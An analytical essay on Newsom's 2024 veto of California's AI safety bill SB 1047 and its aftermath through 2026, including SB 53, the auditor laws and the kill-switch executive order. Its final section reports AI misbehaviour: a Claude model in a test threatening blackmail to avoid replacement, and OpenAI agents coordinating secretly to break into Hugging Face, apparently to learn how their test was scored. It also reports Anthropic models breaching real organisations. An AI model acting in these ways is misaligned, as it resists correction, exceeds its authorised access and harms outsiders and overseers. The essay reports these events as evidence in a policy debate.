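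Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a republished San Francisco Chronicle article, reported that Newsom also mentioned a possible "chilling effect" on open-source developers and told Benioff, "I'm processing that." He said that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and that many people had feelings about it, but he did not know whether many had read it. During the interview he signed several bills on election deepfakes and called them "surgical" in contrast to SB 1047.

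Newsom had not ruled out signing SB 1047. He told the same audience that California had to lead on AI regulation because the federal government was not acting, ABC News reported. He told the Los Angeles Times that backstage he had watched two leading figures in AI go back and forth on the bill between "absolutely" and "absolutely not". But bettors took his remarks as a bad sign. The bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent that day, according to *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary by thezvi, who supported the bill.

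### The veto message

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener on several points in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that California might be justified in acting alone if Congress did not act. As thezvi pointed out, SB 1047 would mainly have required the largest developers to adopt, publish and follow such protocols.

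Newsom first objected to the bill's threshold. He asked whether a law should apply to models based on their cost and computing power or on the "actual risks" they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

Wiener barely answered this point in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying only that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He had defended the threshold in April, telling a Senate committee that a model's abilities grow fairly predictably with the computation used to train it.

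Newsom's technical point was reasonable. Developers can give a small model some of a large model's abilities at much lower cost by training it on the large model's outputs, a method called distillation. But this is a reason to extend the law to small models, not to exempt large ones. A partial law would make the public less safe only if it made people careless, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

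Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. thezvi replied that the bill did not regulate functions. A developer would have had to decide whether its model was safe enough to release, but a business that then used the model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties.

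How a model is used matters a great deal for some dangers. A small model that helps run a power grid can do more damage by malfunctioning than a large one that handles complaints about late parcels. Use matters much less when the danger is deliberate misuse. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, asked on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether al-Qaeda would comply with Californian rules on how to use one of Meta's models if it had fine-tuned that model for terrorism. The academics who wrote to Newsom in support of the bill had asked much the same question before the veto, and Newsom did not answer it in his veto message.

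Newsom's third complaint was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He apparently meant a study of how AI's abilities had grown and where they were heading. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and his own agencies' analyses of threats to California's infrastructure as better examples. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That argument relied on the researchers' standing, and Newsom could have pointed to well-known researchers on the other side. Wiener's April testimony was a better answer, since the threshold of 10^26 operations was itself extrapolated from the performance of existing models.

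Finally, Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". In their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) cited the same number and said that, with so many of the companies in one state, the veto was a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Neither Newsom nor the sponsors estimated how much the bill would have cost those companies.

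Reporters disagreed about why Newsom objected to the bill. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that Newsom considered it too broad, while Roll Call reported him as saying that it "fell short of addressing all the risks". The veto message supports both readings, because Newsom thought the bill covered too few models and too many uses.

### How much he shared with the opponents

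Most of Newsom's objections had appeared in opponents' letters during the spring and summer, but he rejected or ignored several of their other arguments.

| Argument | Opponents who made it | Newsom's message |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses of AI, not models | a16z, Ng, the California Chamber of Commerce coalition | Largely agreed |
| The science is too immature | Lofgren, University of California researchers | Agreed that rules needed more evidence |
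| The bill threatens California's AI industry | Nearly all | Agreed, in milder terms |
| Size is a poor guide to danger | The Chamber's coalition | Agreed, and added that the bill left out small models |
| Leave the matter to the federal government | OpenAI, trade associations, Lofgren | Rejected |
| Developers could go to jail | Y Combinator, a16z | Not mentioned |
| The bill would harm startups and open-source models | Nearly all | Not mentioned |

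Newsom's complaint that the bill was too lenient on small models is the strangest part of his veto message. The Chamber's coalition had also warned about small models, but only to argue against the threshold, and it never asked legislators to cover more companies. Taken literally, Newsom's complaint was a reason to regulate many of the startups that opponents said they were protecting. Alexander wrote that nobody wanted to reject SB 1047 because it was too lenient on small models. He was right about what opponents wanted, although some of them had supplied the warning about small models that Newsom used.

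Newsom's stated reasons for the veto did not include the claim that developers could go to jail, and he did not mention kill switches. Wiener had removed the perjury penalty six weeks earlier, and Newsom seemed to want tougher enforcement in some cases, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". His written case does not depend on false claims about the bill, but those claims may still have affected him indirectly by turning founders and members of Congress against it.

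Newsom also did not simply copy the opponents' letters. The Chamber's coalition had told him that California had 35 of the 50 leading AI companies, but he kept to the figure of 32, which he had already used earlier in the summer, according to ABC News.

### Doubts about the bill's design

Many supporters did not believe that Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones. Twelve days before the veto, he had worried that the bill would discourage open-source developers, and a bill that also covered small models would have discouraged more of them. thezvi thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill. Transformer called Newsom's logic "nonsensical" because more expansive legislation had even less chance of passing.

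If the omission of small models had been Newsom's deciding reason for the veto, he would probably have asked Wiener to include them. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". That same weekend, when Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in heavy driverless trucks, he said legislators had not accepted amendments he offered, the Los Angeles Times reported. He made no such claim about SB 1047. Wiener had an obvious interest in blaming the governor's office, but nothing in the veto message casts doubt on him on this point.

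Newsom's preference for regulating particular uses is easier to believe, because he acted on it. His office said that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, although the list in Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) has 18 entries. Most of them dealt with a specific harm or setting:

- AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content;
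- AB 2602 limited contracts that let companies use digital copies of performers;
- SB 1120 restricted how health insurers could use AI to decide whether treatment was necessary;
- SB 926 made it a crime to distribute realistic fake sexual images of a person in ways likely to cause serious distress.

Another of the new laws, SB 896, did address catastrophes. It required California's Office of Emergency Services to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties, but it did not require developers to test their models.

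AB 2013 fits Newsom's stated principle less well. It required developers of generative AI, from 2026, to publish information about their training data before making a system available to Californians. It exempted some security, aviation and defence systems but not small developers or, as thezvi noted, open models. Newsom was therefore willing to regulate developers directly, whatever their size and however people used their models, at least when they only had to publish information. This suggests he objected less to regulating models than to SB 1047's particular duties, which were heavier and came with a standard of care that courts had never applied to AI.

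A charitable reader could also take Newsom's remarks on size and use as a single argument for a law that sorted systems by risk, and so would include some small models and exempt some large ones. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, thought that Newsom meant at least some of what he wrote, and thezvi could find nobody else who thought so. Even if Ball was right, Newsom did not explain how such a law would deal with a general-purpose model that anyone could put to a dangerous use after its release.

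### Lobbying and donors

Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, said the veto showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called the decision the result of a "pressure campaign" by companies that did not want to be liable for harm. A less partisan source, *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reported that observers considered lobbying by technology and venture capital firms a key factor, along with opposition from Congress.

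Opponents took credit as well. "We won!" Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to his readers a few days after the veto. He thanked these people by name:

- Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, for organising "significant community efforts";
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, for championing openness;
- Yann LeCun, for advocating open research;
- Chris Lengerich of Context Fund, for his legal analysis;
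- Fei-Fei Li and her Stanford institute, which "connected with politicians";
- Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, for organising the accelerator against the bill;
- the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha, for their influence.

The list is good evidence of who worked against the bill, since Ng had no reason to invent their efforts. It is weaker evidence of why Newsom vetoed it, because Ng mentions contact with politicians only in the entry on Li and her institute. Li's institute had been working with the state under Newsom's 2023 executive order on AI, so she probably had access to his administration that most opponents lacked. On the day of the veto, he also named her to help lead a group on AI safeguards. The appointment shows that he trusted her judgement, but it does not prove that she changed his mind about the bill.

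Andreessen, who co-founded a16z, thanked Newsom on X for "siding with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute", Roll Call reported. He contrasted these with "safetyism" and "doomerism", although Newsom had just written that he agreed with Wiener about the need to act before a catastrophe. Andreessen's thanks are not evidence that his firm's campaign influenced the veto, because he would have been just as pleased if the campaign had made no difference.

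Alexander gave the losing side's version, which he took from anonymous supporters of the bill. They thought a16z had run the loudest and most dishonest campaign but might not have had the most political weight. Alexander put more emphasis on Ron Conway, the Democratic donor, and also named the investor Reid Hoffman and Tan. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organise the technology industry behind him and gave $200,000 to the campaign, according to Alexander. The Los Angeles Times independently listed Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000. Newsom therefore had reason to be grateful to Conway, but Alexander only inferred that Newsom was repaying a favour, and he admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

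Newsom often signed bills that the technology industry opposed. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which restricted "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. In 2022 he had signed a children's privacy law, and when NetChoice challenged it in court, he complained directly to technology executives about the lawsuit. But he had also vetoed two bills on driverless trucks and helped to arrange a deal that spared Google and Meta much larger payments to news outlets. His record suggests that the industry's opposition mattered to him but was not enough on its own to get a veto.

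It is hard to say what Newsom would have done without the lobbying. Trade associations had been fighting the bill since March, before his known comments about overregulating AI, so there is no earlier statement of his views on SB 1047 to compare with the later ones. The bill's supporters also had powerful allies, including the service workers' union SEIU and the state's labour federation, so lobbying can explain the veto only if there was also some reason Newsom found the opponents more persuasive.

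### Pressure from other Democrats

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill. A few days later, a Roll Call photographer photographed her sitting next to Newsom at the Democratic National Convention. She had an opportunity to press her case there, but a photograph cannot show what they talked about.

Some of Newsom's later remarks resembled the members' letter. The members wrote that methods for handling AI risks were "still in their infancy", and he called AI "a technology still in its infancy". They complained that the bill addressed hypothetical risks and ignored demonstrable ones, and he used the same two adjectives at Dreamforce. These words are common in debates about technology, so the overlap is suggestive at most. After the veto, Lofgren told KQED that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", which was close to Newsom's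 own complaint.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as the members of Congress had asked, but he rejected one of Lofgren's main arguments, that California should leave the matter to the federal government. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. Pelosi's response also did not match his veto message. She thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", as thezvi reported, although he had just criticised the bill for leaving small models out. If Pelosi had helped to shape his reasoning, she would probably have described it more accurately.

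The House Democrats who opposed the bill may have affected the politics of Newsom's decision more than its reasoning. A Democratic governor who vetoes a bill from a Democratic legislature, against the wishes of several large unions, can expect criticism from his own party. That criticism was easier to bear because Pelosi and eight other House Democrats had already opposed the bill. Newsom might still have vetoed it without their opposition.

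### Presidential ambition

Transformer wrote that Newsom, with "presidential ambitions looming", had decided he could not risk alienating rich donors. He did have donors in the technology industry. But no source quotes him or anyone on his staff weighing the bill this way, and KQED noted that his presidential hopes were presumably on hold while Kamala Harris was running.

Ambition could also have led Newsom to sign. The AI Policy Institute, which had published earlier polls showing support for the bill, worked with Dean Ball on a question that both sides could accept, and varied the order in which respondents heard the arguments. Sixty-two per cent supported SB 1047 and 25 per cent opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour. This was a much fairer test than the earlier polls from the sponsors and the Chamber. Hollywood figures and labour unions, whose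 help a Democratic candidate for president would want, were also asking him to sign. A politician thinking only of his career would have had to weigh the gratitude of a few wealthy people against the mild approval of many voters, most of whom would probably never hear about the bill.

Ball suspected that Newsom deliberately announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that few people would notice. Newsom may have done so, but 29 September was also the day before the deadline for acting on bills, and his office published a long announcement about AI that afternoon. A governor with no plans to run for office again could easily have done the same.

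### Newsom's view of the economy

The best-documented explanation for the veto is that Newsom thought the bill might damage an industry he valued and that California depended on. He said so in public before the decision, and he had been attached to the industry since long before SB 1047. The founders of Google attended his wedding in 2008, and Benioff is godfather to his eldest child. In *Citizenville*, his 2013 book on technology and government, he described being embarrassed as mayor of San Francisco when the president of Estonia told him that Estonians had been paying for parking by phone for years. Lorena Gonzalez, the leader of the California Labor Federation, was criticizing him when she told the Los Angeles Times, "His favorite word is 'innovation'."

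He also had a practical reason to protect the industry. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress pointed out that taxes from a healthy technology sector help pay for the state's social programmes. O'Boyle was speaking for the industry, but any governor of California has to consider that revenue.

thezvi argued that investors did not see SB 1047 as a real threat to the industry. If the bill would have seriously slowed AI, shares in companies such as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, should have risen when the bill's chances of becoming law fell. They did not move noticeably on 17 September or on the first trading day after the veto. This is some evidence against predictions of disaster, but a modest effect would not have been detectable. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 2 per cent, a drop of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances should have raised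 the share price by about half a per cent, which is less than it often moves on an ordinary day. Share prices are also little guide to the effect on private startups or to whether Meta would have kept releasing its models.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento lacked the technical knowledge to predict how the bill would affect the industry. With so many companies warning of a chilling effect, he suggested, a veto may have looked to Newsom like "the safer step". Kousser was guessing at Newsom's thinking, but his account fits Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce, where the governor said the bill could have a "chilling effect", the same phrase its opponents used.

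On this account, Newsom was already concerned about the economy, and the campaign only had to persuade him that SB 1047 could harm it. Legislators had heard the same warnings since March, and large majorities in both houses passed the bill anyway. Some may have voted yes because they expected a veto. If that does not explain the difference, the warnings probably persuaded Newsom because he was more inclined than most legislators to believe them.

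## What followed the veto, October 2024 to December 2026

### The governor's expert group

Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, helped design its replacement as a leader of the group that Newsom had announced on the day of the veto. Her co-leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the open letter asking for a veto, also worked on the group's report.

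The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The Governor of California's office (2025) said the group had focused on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, which was almost exactly what Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked. The report's approach was "trust but verify", according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). The staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), drew on these recommendations:

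- developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them;
- developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily;
- independent evaluators should check developers' safety practices;
- legislators should consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.

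The group argued for disclosure by citing the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It also warned that sufficiently capable systems might deceive their developers to get around safety controls, so it wanted oversight of how companies used models internally.

The group partly agreed with SB 1047's critics about thresholds. It wrote that no single measure was adequate for every purpose, and that legislators should be able to change both what a threshold measures and its value. It also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies could build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

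### How SB 53 became law

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and by September it was an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. The committee's staff called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Legislators narrowed it further that month to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

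The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that he presented it in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

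| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some large fine-tunes | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plans | A detailed protocol, published with redactions; reasonable care required; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Large developers publish and follow a framework of their own design, and summarise their risk assessments at release |
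| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controlled | None |
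| Liability | Attorney General could seek damages and court orders | No new liability for harm a model causes |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone was harmed |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Under SB 1047, a court could have ordered a large developer to improve a safety plan that included no test of whether its model could help with biological weapons. SB 53 sets no standard for how good a plan must be, so the state would have to rely on public criticism to change it. If the developer promised the test and then skipped it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty under SB 53. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

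In one respect the new law is stricter, because a company can owe a penalty merely for failing to publish a document.

SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024 than to the bill Newsom vetoed. It lets companies write their own plans, gives them 15 days to report most incidents and does not extend whistleblower protections to contractors, all of which Anthropic had requested. The largest difference from Anthropic's request is that SB 53 leaves liability for a catastrophe to existing law, whereas Anthropic had wanted companies with defective plans to share that liability.

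### The objections SB 53 answered

SB 53 has nothing like the perjury clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can lead only to a civil penalty, and the enacted law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 also puts a much lighter burden on startups. A company with little revenue that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it, report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it does not need a safety framework. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model would apparently have these duties only if it used more than 10^26 operations itself, over three times the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047. However, SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so more small companies will have these duties as computing gets cheaper.

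SB 53 left out two SB 1047 provisions that would have applied to open-weight models, the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company can publish a model's weights if it also publishes the required report. SB 53 requires a company to keep its own promises, so opponents no longer had to ask what a court would consider reasonable care.

SB 53 did not meet the demand to regulate uses of AI instead of models or leave the matter to the federal government. Its one concession on federal rules allowed California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

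SB 53 did not address the first objection in Newsom's veto message, that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Its own findings state that models from small companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Newsom may have signed it because he had changed his mind, or because he thought the gap mattered less in a law about disclosure, but his decision to sign makes it harder to believe that leaving out small models was a decisive reason for the veto.

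### How the opponents of 2024 responded

Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators in a letter that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It argued that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. As in 2024, the law would place little extra burden on Anthropic.

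The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. This was softer than their request for a veto the year before, and they thanked Wiener for his changes. They still wanted:

- a law that depended on a model's risk, not its developer's revenue;
- a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified;
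- stronger protection for trade secrets;
- 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

They objected that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error." The complaint about modified models was the most familiar, but it was much weaker than before because SB 53 created no liability for what those models did.

The three associations also complained that SB 53 left out risky models from small companies, though the Chamber's coalition had never asked legislators to cover such models in 2024. They quoted the expert group's warning about company size, which was a fair reading of the report. But the coalition had told Newsom that it would support a bill in 2025, and its leading members did not support SB 53, even though it was much less demanding than SB 1047.

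Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright, but the bill drew far fewer opponents than SB 1047. The committee's register lists nine, compared with more than 150 in a Senate tally for SB 1047. The register also lists more than 50 supporters, though Encode appears under three names. The committee cautioned that some organisations might not have updated their positions since the latest amendments.

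A16z, Y Combinator, Meta and OpenAI do not appear in the register on either side, but three of them commented elsewhere. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European rules. He did not name SB 53, but its clause on federal reporting standards met a small part of his request. The request was a change from 2024, when OpenAI had argued that only the federal government should regulate advanced models. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. In September 2025 Jaikumar Ramaswamy and a colleague at a16z argued that many state AI bills might violate the Commerce Clause, as Ramaswamy had argued about SB 1047. The firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, later praised some of SB 53's provisions for startups but objected to states taking the lead.

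The industry also turned to elections. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to spend. Wiener won Pelosi's seat in Congress in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026).

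### Auditors and the return of the kill switch

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* has a misleading headline, because neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as SB 1047 would have. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work:

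- SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the company's use of such an audit is relevant to the case but does not decide it.
- AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement.

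McNerney said SB 813 formalised one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert group, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. It did so only partly, because the group had emphasised independent evaluation and SB 813 left it optional. The two laws address a problem Dario Amodei had raised about SB 1047, that a state with no experience of auditing AI might set poor rules for auditors. California will now have time to develop those rules before deciding whether to make audits compulsory.

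Newsom went further nine days later, on 18 September, when he signed an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines in the new laws and told state agencies to consult experts on stronger ones. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals for the agencies to consider, including stationing auditors inside leading AI companies, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

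Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom's executive order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The opponents' phrase "kill switch" now appeared in the headline of an official announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The four experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

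The order gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported. It did not require anyone to build a kill switch, but officials had to judge whether one was technically feasible, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. They would face the question of what a shutdown duty should mean for a model that people have already downloaded, as legislators had for much of 2024.

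Newsom attributed his urgency to Washington's failure to act "when AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation". At the end of September he left open calling legislators back for a special session, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. He was due to leave office in January 2027, so his successor would inherit most of these decisions.

### The predictions about California's AI industry

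Opponents predicted in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California, deter investors and stop the release of open models. Nobody can check these predictions directly because the bill never took effect. The response to SB 53 is only weak evidence, because that law has no shutdown duty, standard of care or compulsory audits, and companies that accept it might still have left over SB 1047. The response would have been much more informative if companies had left, because leaving over a disclosure law would have made the warnings about a stricter one more credible.

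There is no sign that AI companies left California. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in March, reports that the state was home to 33 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, up from 32 in his veto message. The increase means little, and the state has an interest in reporting a high number. The count also misses small startups, the main concern in Y Combinator's argument that companies would relocate. SB 53 had been in force for only three months when Newsom issued the order.

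Investors have not abandoned the companies most exposed to California's rules either. In September 2026 OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters. Such strong investor enthusiasm could easily hide a modest cost from regulation. OpenAI is also one of the richest companies in the industry, while the bill's opponents based their case on investment in young ones.

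Chinese companies moved ahead in open models even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Opponents had warned that the bill would give China the lead in open AI by discouraging companies such as Meta from publishing their models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, less than four months after the veto, and Assembly staff soon listed it among the world's frontier models. By September 2026, three Chinese models had the highest scores in a comparison of open-weight models that Xiaomi published and SiliconANGLE reported. Xiaomi had made one of the three, so the comparison was not independent.

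American companies kept publishing models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. An opponent of SB 1047 could also argue that the bill would have put American developers even further behind, and nothing that happened rules this out. But the bill's defeat did not prevent the Chinese lead from developing.

### Whether the harms were still hypothetical

Opponents also called the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent hypothetical. When Assembly staff reviewed the evidence in September 2025, their examples of AI models escaping human control still came from tests. In one test, researchers told a Claude model that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. Staff noted that experts disagreed about how much such results mattered.

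In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, had joined Mozilla's letter about SB 1047. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

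Anthropic had similar failures. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

None of this was a critical harm under SB 1047, because the reported breaches don't appear to have caused deaths or losses on the scale the bill required. But the agents' break-ins to company computers could fit one of the bill's categories, crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. The damage was small partly because of what the agents happened to be looking for. The claim that no AI model had caused a catastrophe was still true in 2026, but it was no longer reasonable to treat a model attacking outsiders on its own as speculation.

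It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The bill required developers to test a model before using it in-house, but not if they were only evaluating it, and these agents were taking part in an evaluation. The duty to protect models against misuse might have led to better isolation. A shutdown capability would have helped only if someone had known to use it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

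SB 1047 might have made more difference afterwards, because its 72-hour reporting rule covered models that acted on their own, provided the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and a company could dispute that it did. In September 2025, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm in response to opponents. A year later, Newsom asked in an executive order whether the definition should include incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.
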